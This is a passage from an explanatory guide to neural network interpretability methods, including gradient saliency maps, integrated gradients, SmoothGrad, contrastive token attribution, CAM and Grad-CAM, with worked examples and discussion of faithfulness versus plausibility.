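# Saliency maps, activation maximization and attention weights as explanations of neural networks

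## What the three techniques show and when to use each

A neural network is a program that uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic through repeated small corrections, so nobody can tell from the code why a network labelled one scan as a tumour and the next as healthy tissue. Researchers use saliency maps, activation maximization and attention weights to look for such reasons in signals that the network produces. A saliency map marks the parts of an input on which an output depended. Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, generates an input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Attention weights show which input positions a transformer, the type of network behind today's language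 models, draws information from.

The techniques are about as old as the networks they explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) starts the modern period of its history of the subject with Zeiler and Fergus, who inspected the filters of the image classifier AlexNet in 2014. They found that early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Simonyan and colleagues had published gradient-based saliency maps the year before. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted attention weights for a translation network in 2014, three years before the first transformer. Transformers led to much more work of this kind, and by 2019 researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explained anything.

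### The parts of a network

Consider a small classifier that sorts grey photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into cats, dogs and cars. Its input is 1,024 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer is a set of, say, 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b)

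The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that photograph. A second layer does the same with the 100 activations instead of the pixels, and so on up to a last layer with one output per class. These outputs are the logits, the network's raw scores. Suppose a photograph gets 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for car. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

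"Unit" is the general word for whichever of these quantities an explanation targets. A unit may be a neuron, a logit, or a direction in a layer, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the layer's neurons. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, it may also be a channel, the grid of activations produced by sliding one small set of weights across the whole picture.

The gradient measures how much an output changes per small change in each input value. If the gradient of the cat logit at some pixel is 0.3, then brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.03. This is approximate because the gradient holds only for small changes, and a large change can have quite a different effect. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to determine which way to adjust them. Computing the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, with the weights fixed, gives 1,024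 numbers, one per pixel, and this 32 by 32 grid is the simplest saliency map.

Real networks differ from this one mostly in size, which is why people want a summary at all. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single image. A list of all those operations would be a complete explanation, but it would be too long to be useful to a person.

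A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input (for text, each word or piece of a word) and updates these lists layer by layer. In every layer, several attention heads mix information between positions. Each head has its own attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each receiving position.

### What each technique answers

A saliency map shows which parts of a particular input mattered to a particular output. The maps for "cat" and "dog" can differ on the same photograph because each starts from a different logit. Gradient methods compute the logit's sensitivity to every pixel at once, while occlusion methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the logit falls. "Mattered" also means slightly different things in different methods. Gilpin and colleagues observe that techniques strike different balances between highlighting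 regions where the network is highly active and regions where a change would most affect the output.

A saliency map shows which region of an image mattered to the network, but not what the network found there. If the map highlights a cat's head, the network could be detecting ears, fur, or the pattern of the sofa behind the head. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) calls this a fundamental problem of attribution methods.

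Activation maximization shows what kind of input drives a given unit. It starts from noise rather than a photograph and adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as the search can. The resulting image might show fur texture or wheel-like circles. In 2018, Olah and colleagues combined this technique with saliency maps by computing attributions at a hidden layer, where each high-scoring part can have its own visualization.

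Attention weights are narrower in scope and show only which positions a head draws information from. In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", if a head at the position of "it" gives a weight of 0.7 to "cat", then 70 per cent of that head's mix at "it" comes from the position of "cat". The weight describes one step in the middle of the computation, and the final output may not depend on that step, since other heads and later layers may cancel its result or not use it. For readers who want to know which inputs were most relevant to a prediction, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that saliency methods are more suitable than attention.

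The three techniques also differ in scope. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which compares more than 50 surveys, defines a local explanation as one of an individual decision ("Why was this example classified as a car?") and a global explanation as one of the model and its logic as a whole. A saliency map is local, and the map for another photograph of a cat may differ. A set of attention weights is also local, although a researcher who collects them over thousands of sentences can start to describe what a head generally attends to. An image from activation maximization is closer to a global explanation because it describes a unit without reference to a particular input, but one unit is a very small part of a model's logic. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate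 category of "semi-local" explanations, which deal with what the samples of one class have in common. An image generated to maximise the cat logit is close to this category.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can easily have one without the other, and people can judge only plausibility by eye.

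A saliency map that traces a dog's outline can convince a viewer that the network recognised the dog by its shape, even when the outline reflects nothing the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing all of a network's trained weights with random numbers and computing the maps again. Some popular methods gave similar maps for the trained network and the random one. If the dog's outline appears in both maps, it cannot come from anything the network learned.

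A saliency map can look wrong and still be faithful to the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes image models that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the fisherman holding it, to show how far a model's cues can differ from the cues people use. Most people would think the method had failed if its map highlighted the fingers, even though the map would be accurate. Researchers who choose the saliency method with the most sensible-looking maps will therefore tend to reject the maps that expose a fault in the network. Gilpin and colleagues cite a related warning from Herman that relying on human judgement can lead researchers to build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones.

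*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies that explained deep networks for diagnosing conditions from recorded speech. Its overview, which records technical checks on the explanations separately from human evaluation, lists a quantitative check for only seven studies. Six of those repeated the work across data sets, and the seventh compared the result with annotations. None of the 30 had clinicians or other users evaluate the explanations, so most of these studies tested neither faithfulness nor plausibility in any formal way.

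### An unsettled label

In the sense that puts saliency maps, activation maximization and attention weights together, a representation-based method is any technique that explains a network by displaying its own signals: gradients, activations or attention weights. One possible reason for stretching the word "representation" to cover saliency appears in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*, which describes such maps as the result of tracing a model's internal representations backward from the prediction to the input. The nearest thing to this grouping in a recent taxonomy has another name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, class the visualization of weights, activations and gradients as "observation-based" work, and set it against "intervention-based" work, which alters the network or its inputs to see what follows.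 Their line is a helpful one because it points at a weakness that the three techniques largely share: seeing a signal inside a network does not establish that the output depended on it. (Gradients sit awkwardly here, since a gradient already predicts the effect of a very small change.)

Most surveys put the three techniques in separate categories. They agree most about saliency maps, which they nearly always treat as a distinct family. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, call that family "attributional" and make it one of four paradigms, alongside behavioural, concept-based and mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues call it "input attribution" and cover it briefly because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. Sharkey and colleagues place attribution in a line of research aimed at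 explaining why a model made one particular decision.

Activation maximization is usually classed with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues count feature visualization as early work in that field because it sought "global" explanations of what components do across many decisions. Barez and colleagues likewise credit the feature visualization studies of 2017 and after with laying the field's foundation. Their own definition of mechanistic analysis has since become stricter. It requires intervening on the network's internals as well as observing them, so a generated image alone does not qualify.

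Of the three techniques, attention is the one that sources classify least consistently. Gilpin and colleagues count it among "explanation-producing systems" because the designer builds the weights into the architecture. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) similarly calls it an "in-model" method, in contrast to the post hoc methods that people apply to a finished network. Ebraheem and colleagues put attention in its own category. Barez and colleagues mention plots of attention patterns among the forms that mechanistic findings take. Sharkey and colleagues discuss attention heads as candidate units for decomposing a network, and add that studying attention patterns can often mislead. The meaning of the term also varies. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) uses "attention based explanations" for heat maps that come from gradients and involve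 no attention weights.

"Representation" often refers to other methods, such as probing and steering. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on a layer's activations to see whether they contain some property, such as a word's part of speech. In steering, or representation engineering, the researcher changes the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Bereska and Gavves place both under concept-based interpretability, and Barez and colleagues give each a section separate from saliency. Ebraheem and colleagues put 12 of their 30 studies in a category named "model-internal representation analysis", against seven for gradient saliency and two for attention. But nine of those 12 used t-SNE, which flattens activations into a two-dimensional scatter plot, and activation maximization is missing from their list of methods. Only Gilpin and colleagues use the word for one of the three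 techniques. Their "representation" group includes the visualization of single units, while saliency maps go under "processing". A literature search on the label alone will therefore return mostly probing, steering and scatter plots, and any count of papers in the group depends on how the reviewers define it.

### Choosing a technique

The choice of technique depends first on the question being asked, and then often on access to the network. *The privacy-explainability trade-off* points out that gradient-based methods need the network's internals, whereas perturbation methods such as occlusion usually work with any model that returns an output. If a company offers a model only through an online service, outside users normally can't use gradients, activation maximization or attention weights, which leaves occlusion and similar methods.

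Gradient maps take less computation than maps made by covering parts of the image. A plain gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Covering a 224 by 224 pixel image with a 16 by 16 patch, moved so that its positions do not overlap, takes 196 forward passes, and a finer map takes many more. *Saliency-Bench* reports that gradient methods are efficient but can be sensitive to noise in the model.

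The stakes also matter. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but insufficient by itself where safety requires an account of the internal computation. They also note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, which is a good reason to run more than one. The table gives a check for each technique, and a picture that has not been checked this way is best treated as a guess about the network.

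| Question | Technique | Access needed | Cost | Check it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this input mattered to this output? | Saliency map from gradients | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass; more for methods that average several maps | Randomise the weights and see whether the map changes; remove the marked parts and see whether the output changes |
| The same question, for a model with hidden internals | Saliency map from occlusion | Outputs only | One forward pass per covered patch, often hundreds | Repeat with another patch size and another filling |
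| What kind of input drives this unit? | Activation maximization | Weights and gradients | Many forward and backward passes per image | Compare with real inputs that activate the unit strongly; generate several images in case the unit responds to unrelated things |
| From which positions does this head draw information? | Attention weights | Internal values during a run; no gradients | One forward pass | Alter the weights or remove the head and see whether the output changes |

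## Making a saliency map from gradients

Since training already relies on gradients, a plain gradient map needs very little new code. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the basic procedure for image classifiers. Most later gradient methods change one of its steps:

1. Choose the output to explain: a logit, a probability, or the difference between two logits.
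2. Run the network on the input.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every input value.
4. Reduce the result to one number per pixel, or per token for text (a token is a word or piece of a word).
5. Display these numbers over the input.

Simonyan and colleagues started from a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. For small changes to a given photograph, a deep network behaves almost like such a classifier, with the gradient as its weights. They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and used the maps to enter a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used colour to extend the marked region before drawing a box around it. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against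 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a fair result for a network trained without information about where objects were, and it suggests that the gradient carries some information about location.

### Which output to explain

The logit is usually a better target than the probability, because a probability also depends on all the other classes. For the earlier photograph, with 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for car, the gradient of the cat probability works out as

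0.66 × (0.34 × cat gradient − 0.24 × dog gradient − 0.10 × car gradient)

where the gradients inside the brackets are those of the logits. A pixel can therefore stand out on the "cat" map only because brightening it lowers the dog logit. The map also fades as the network becomes more certain. At a cat probability of 0.999 the two factors in front of the cat gradient multiply to about 0.001, however strong the evidence in the picture.

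In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe a related problem for methods that divide an output's total change among the inputs. Suppose two inputs can each add 100 to a logit, and the probability is 0.5 when both are absent. With one present, the probability rises to almost 1, and that input gets 0.5 credit. With both present, the probability is still about 1, so each gets 0.25, although each adds as much to the logit as before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend attributing changes in the logit rather than the probability.

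A map of one logit can also mislead, because it marks parts of the input that raise every logit by the same amount and so leave the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average logit over all classes removes this effect, and so does explaining the difference between two logits. The gradient of "cat logit minus dog logit" shows what favours cat over dog, which is often what someone investigating a mistake wants to know.

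### From the gradient to a picture

Each pixel in a colour photograph has three values and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Shrikumar and colleagues added the gradients together. If a pixel's gradients are 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, the largest absolute value is 0.3 and the sum is 0, so the pixel can be bright on one map and blank on the other.

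Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signs informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer pictures of ordinary photographs from absolute values. Their explanation is that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale runs up to the largest value, the map can be almost entirely black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. Each of these choices can change what a viewer concludes, even though the network and the gradient stay the same, so anyone publishing a map should state them.

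### Gradient times input

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. In a weighted sum, a pixel with weight 0.3 and brightness 0.8 contributes 0.24 to the score, while a black pixel with the same weight contributes nothing. Gradient times input applies this idea to deep networks by multiplying each input value by its gradient. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input value were zero.

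Multiplying the gradient by the input tends to give sharper maps, though Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the input image. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even when the gradient has none. Pixels with the value zero can never appear in the map, so if black is zero, the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background will leave the ball unmarked.

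Gradient-times-input scores can also jump when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the score are both zero. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the neuron's constant gets −10.

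### Saturation

A more serious failure occurs when a network already has more evidence than it needs. Take a function with two inputs:

f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

A network might add the evidence for "cat" from the ears, x₁, to the evidence from the whiskers, x₂, and cap the output at 1. When x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. The saliency map is blank, even though the output would fall to 0 if both inputs were 0.

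This is called saturation, where an input can have a large effect overall even though a small change to it has none. Removing inputs one at a time does not always solve the problem. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero still leaves the output at 1, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out for a network of the same kind.

How often saturation occurs depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by importance and erased the top ones to turn one digit into another. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, a method that corrects for saturation, so they inferred that saturation was uncommon on that data.

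### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed to measure the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual input. The baseline x′ is a reference input such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input value has moved:

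IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the chosen output, i is the index of one input value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

For the saturated function with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (1.5α, 0.5α) and their sum is 2α. Below α = 0.5 the sum is less than 1 and both gradients are 1. Above α = 0.5 the function is flat and both gradients are 0. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each input, and the attributions are

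- x₁: 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- x₂: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

They add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rises between the baseline and the input.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 per cent of the exact result, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't. In the example, five evenly spaced steps (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) give an average gradient of 0.4 and attributions of 0.6 and 0.2. These add up to only 0.8, so five steps are too few. With 25 steps the total is 0.96.

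### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method by listing properties, or axioms, that an attribution method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one value only and give different outputs, that value must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this under saturation.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. For instance, min(x, 1) and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) are the same function written in two ways.
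- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.
- Dummy: a value that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: two values that play interchangeable roles, and are equal in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

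Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. The 2017 paper also argued that only methods that accumulate gradients along some path satisfy a core group of these axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. It proves four replacement results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a defined class that meets certain conditions. One result uses linearity, completeness, dummy and a stronger condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity.

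Even where a uniqueness proof holds, it does not make the attributions the only reasonable ones. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, 1, and x₂ none, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give one input all the credit, because the output would be 0 without the other. Both results add up to 1 and so satisfy completeness, which leaves the user to decide whether "importance" should mean being the limiting factor or being necessary.

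### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the input, so the attributions depend on the baseline. With baseline (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the example function already equals 1 at the start of the path. It stays flat as the sum rises from 1 to 2, so both attributions are zero. These zeros are correct because the outputs at (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) are the same, which leaves no difference to explain. With baseline (0, 0.5), the output rises from 0.5 to 1. The attribution is 0.5 for x₁ and zero for x₂, which doesn't change along the path.

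In photographs, the same rule gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, so a black baseline hides a black ball just as gradient times input does. With a white or blurred baseline, the ball could appear in the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score close to zero, so that the attributions explain nearly the whole output, and that contains no signal of its own. Someone could change a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its elephant score is zero, but using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope picture in the attributions for "elephant". A black image and an image of random noise both avoid this problem, and black tends to show edges more cleanly.

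Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference input by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For white digits on black, they used an all-black image because black is the background. For DNA, an all-zero input wouldn't represent a real sequence, so they used the typical frequency of each letter (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G in their simulated data). They also got sensible results by averaging over several shuffled versions of the original sequence, which contain the same letters in random order.

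Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other baselines, including the average of the data, examples sampled from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image. Using several sampled examples makes the map less dependent on any one baseline, but 20 baselines with 50 steps each require 1,000 gradient computations for one map. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline and similar choices with the map. Researchers can test a finding by computing the map from two baselines that both seem reasonable. If the finding appears with only one of them, it applies to the comparison with that baseline, not to the prediction in general.

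### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps usually have isolated bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because gradients fluctuate with very small changes to the image. They tracked one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph imperceptibly. The gradient changed considerably, even though the network classified every version correctly.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes several copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps:

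SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + M(x + noise₂) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

where M is the ordinary gradient map and n is the number of copies.

The function min(x, 1) shows the effect. Its gradient is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above, so at x = 1.2 the raw gradient is 0. If the noise is either +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, half the copies lie at 1.7, where the gradient is 0, and half at 0.7, where it is 1, so the average is 0.5. SmoothGrad can therefore detect some influence that the raw gradient misses because of saturation. But the value depends on the noise. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, only 30 per cent of the copies fall below 1 and the average is 0.3. Unlike integrated gradients, SmoothGrad does not guarantee that the scores add up to a particular total.

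Smilkov and colleagues used Gaussian noise and got the best maps when its standard deviation was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond about 50 noisy copies. They could also smooth integrated gradients this way, but had to repeat the whole calculation for every copy.

The evidence for SmoothGrad in that paper is visual. The researchers inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information. Later work found that the method also adds noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining speckle to noisy copies of the image whose pixel values fall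 outside the valid range. For example, a fully white pixel exceeds the maximum value in about half of the copies. The paper puts the share of this added noise at up to about 12.6 per cent.

### Gradients for language models

For text, a saliency method takes gradients with respect to each token's embedding, because a word itself can't change by a small amount. The embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a language model converts the token into before processing it. The method must then reduce each token's gradients to a single score.

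Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.2, −0.5). Adding the absolute gradients gives 0.7, and the gradient's length is 0.54. Both measure sensitivity and have no sign. Gradient times input, applied to text, multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds the results, which gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The negative sign indicates that, to a first approximation, the token lowers the output.

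The choice of target matters more for text than for images, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Gradient times input for "barking" gave most of the credit to "from". That is correct in a way, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain the choice of verb. They therefore took the gradient of a difference:

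logit of the chosen token − logit of an alternative token

The word "dog" favoured "barking" when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" favoured it when the alternative was "walking". A single backward pass is still enough, because the software can treat the difference as one output.

To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" requires "themselves" instead of "herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, for both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, and ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The test measures agreement with linguistics more directly than faithfulness, because the models may not use the same word that a grammarian would. In a small study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured.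 Their accuracy was modestly higher with explanations, at 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version, compared with 61.4 per cent without an explanation.

Some questions have no single alternative. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the ordinary backward pass and change the quantity it starts from. Their method takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes all the logits, and picks one direction in it. A token's score is the length of the gradient along that direction. There are three versions:

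- Semantic Scope uses the direction that produces one token's logit, and is the same as an ordinary gradient-length map.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change would alter the whole set of next-token probabilities the most. This suits translation, where several wordings may be equally good.
- Temperature Scope uses the length of the hidden state, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices, and so shows which tokens make it confident.

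The obvious measure of change in a set of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore at its minimum for the unchanged input, where every gradient is zero, so a direct gradient map would be blank. In Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues use the curvature at this minimum to choose the direction, and can calculate this from the logits without another pass through the network.

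They compared their methods with older gradient methods by removing tokens and observing how the predictions changed, using two data sets and six open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Fisher and Temperature Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set. In one example, a map of the logit for "liberal" highlighted the word "Columbia" in a description of a person, and a map for "conservative" highlighted "the South". A developer could investigate this as a possible political bias, although it's impossible to tell from a single prompt how general it is.

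Integrated gradients also works on embeddings, but text has no obvious baseline equivalent to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding for every token. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Masked tokens are a more natural baseline for diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, because masks are a normal part of their input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the fully masked prompt as its baseline. By completeness, the token scores at each step add up to the effect of showing the model the prompt instead of masking it. A token with a negative score counts against the text the model is producing.

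### Long answers and their cost

A model that writes a paragraph makes a new prediction for every token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each prediction as a separate classification, with its own scores for the prompt and everything the model has written so far. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) likewise notes that attribution has to proceed step by step for these models, and that scores from different methods vary in scale and in how many tokens they mark.

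For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, making a plain gradient map for each answer token takes 500 backward passes and produces about 625,000 scores. Integrated gradients with 100 steps would take 50,000 passes. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens and taking one plain gradient of the total requires much less computation. The resulting map shows which tokens the answer as a whole depended on, but not which tokens each part of it depended on. Another option is to make maps only for the few answer tokens that matter, such as a name, a number or the word "not".

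Long answers also make the maps harder to interpret. If a model writes out its reasoning before its conclusion, the map for the conclusion may mark mostly the reasoning, since those tokens have become part of the input. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, one has to trace the scores back through the reasoning.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, faced both problems in training models that answer questions about images. They wanted the training signal to include a map for every token of each of eight sampled answers per question. They considered most existing methods too computationally demanding because these need gradients or many forward passes, so they calculated each image region's direct contribution to a logit from values the model had already computed. They accept that such maps may be less faithful than gradient-based ones. In their deletion and insertion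 tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, the maps mostly matched or beat those of six other methods, which included Grad-CAM but not integrated gradients.

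## Making a saliency map from internal layers, relevance rules or occlusion

A gradient passes back through every layer of the network to reach the pixels, and in a deep network it can become so irregular that the maps for two different classes look much the same. Researchers have tried to avoid this by stopping the backward pass at a late layer, replacing the gradient with other rules for passing scores backward, or ignoring the network's internals and covering parts of the input.

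### Class activation mapping

In the late layers of a convolutional network, each channel is a grid that keeps the layout of the image. Its top-left cell, for example, responds mainly to the top-left part of the image. By this stage a channel may respond to something as specific as an animal's ear, so a late layer holds information about both what is in the image and where it is.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned this into a map called class activation mapping, or CAM. It works for networks that finish in a particular way: they average each channel over its grid, then compute each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. Write fₖ(x, y) for the activation of channel k at one cell and wₖ for the weight from channel k to the cat logit. Leaving out constants and the division by the number of cells, the logit is

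Σₖ wₖ × (sum of fₖ over all cells) = sum over all cells of (Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y))

The two sides are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter. The bracket on the right is one cell's share of the logit, and these shares form the map.

Take a 2 by 2 grid with two channels. Channel 1 responds to cat ears and has weight 0.5, while channel 2 responds to car wheels and has weight −0.25:

0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]

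The ear at the top left raises the cat logit by 0.5, the wheel at the bottom right lowers it by 0.5, and the total is zero.

Software displays the map by stretching the grid over the photograph. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of this example would cover 112 by 112 pixels. Zhou and colleagues used grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, and at that size each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. That is fine enough to distinguish an animal's head from its tail, but not to pick out individual whiskers. The stretching also produces the soft edges of the coloured blobs in published maps. The position of a blob is approximate too, because every convolutional layer widens the area that feeds into a cell, so a cell can respond to pixels well outside its own patch.

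CAM's main drawback is that it requires retraining the network. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of several well-known classifiers with the averaging step and trained the resulting networks further on 1.3 million images. Most of the networks lost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. AlexNet lost more, with its error rising from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, until they added two convolutional layers. Their best network located objects with an error of 42.9 per cent, or 37.1 per cent with extra rules for choosing boxes, compared with 46.4 per cent for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. The maps also differed between classes. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

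### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by using gradients in place of the weights wₖ. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the channels of a late convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every cell of every channel.
3. Average each channel's gradients over its grid, which gives one weight αₖ per channel.
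4. Add up the channels multiplied by their weights, and set negative results to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ)

In the type of network that CAM requires, the gradient is the same at every cell of a channel and proportional to wₖ, so CAM and Grad-CAM differ only in scale and in the last step. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other final layers, including ones that write captions or answer questions about a picture. One such network answered "red" to a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. The Grad-CAM map for that answer marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

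The last step changes the worked example from [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]] to [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]], which removes the wheel from the map. A photograph with the same ear and no wheel would produce an identical map, even though its cat logit would be higher by 0.5. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative cells because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. That is a good reason when the aim is to find the cat, but it removes the evidence that explains why the cat logit is so low. They recover this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. The weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], which marks the wheel. Skipping the last step and showing positive and negative cells in two colours is just as easy.

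A Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is among the maps that need the least computation. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps become much less specific to a class closer to the input. To test faithfulness, they compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method described below. They conclude that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, but a correlation of 0.254 is low, so Grad-CAM and occlusion maps can still mark quite different regions of the same photograph.

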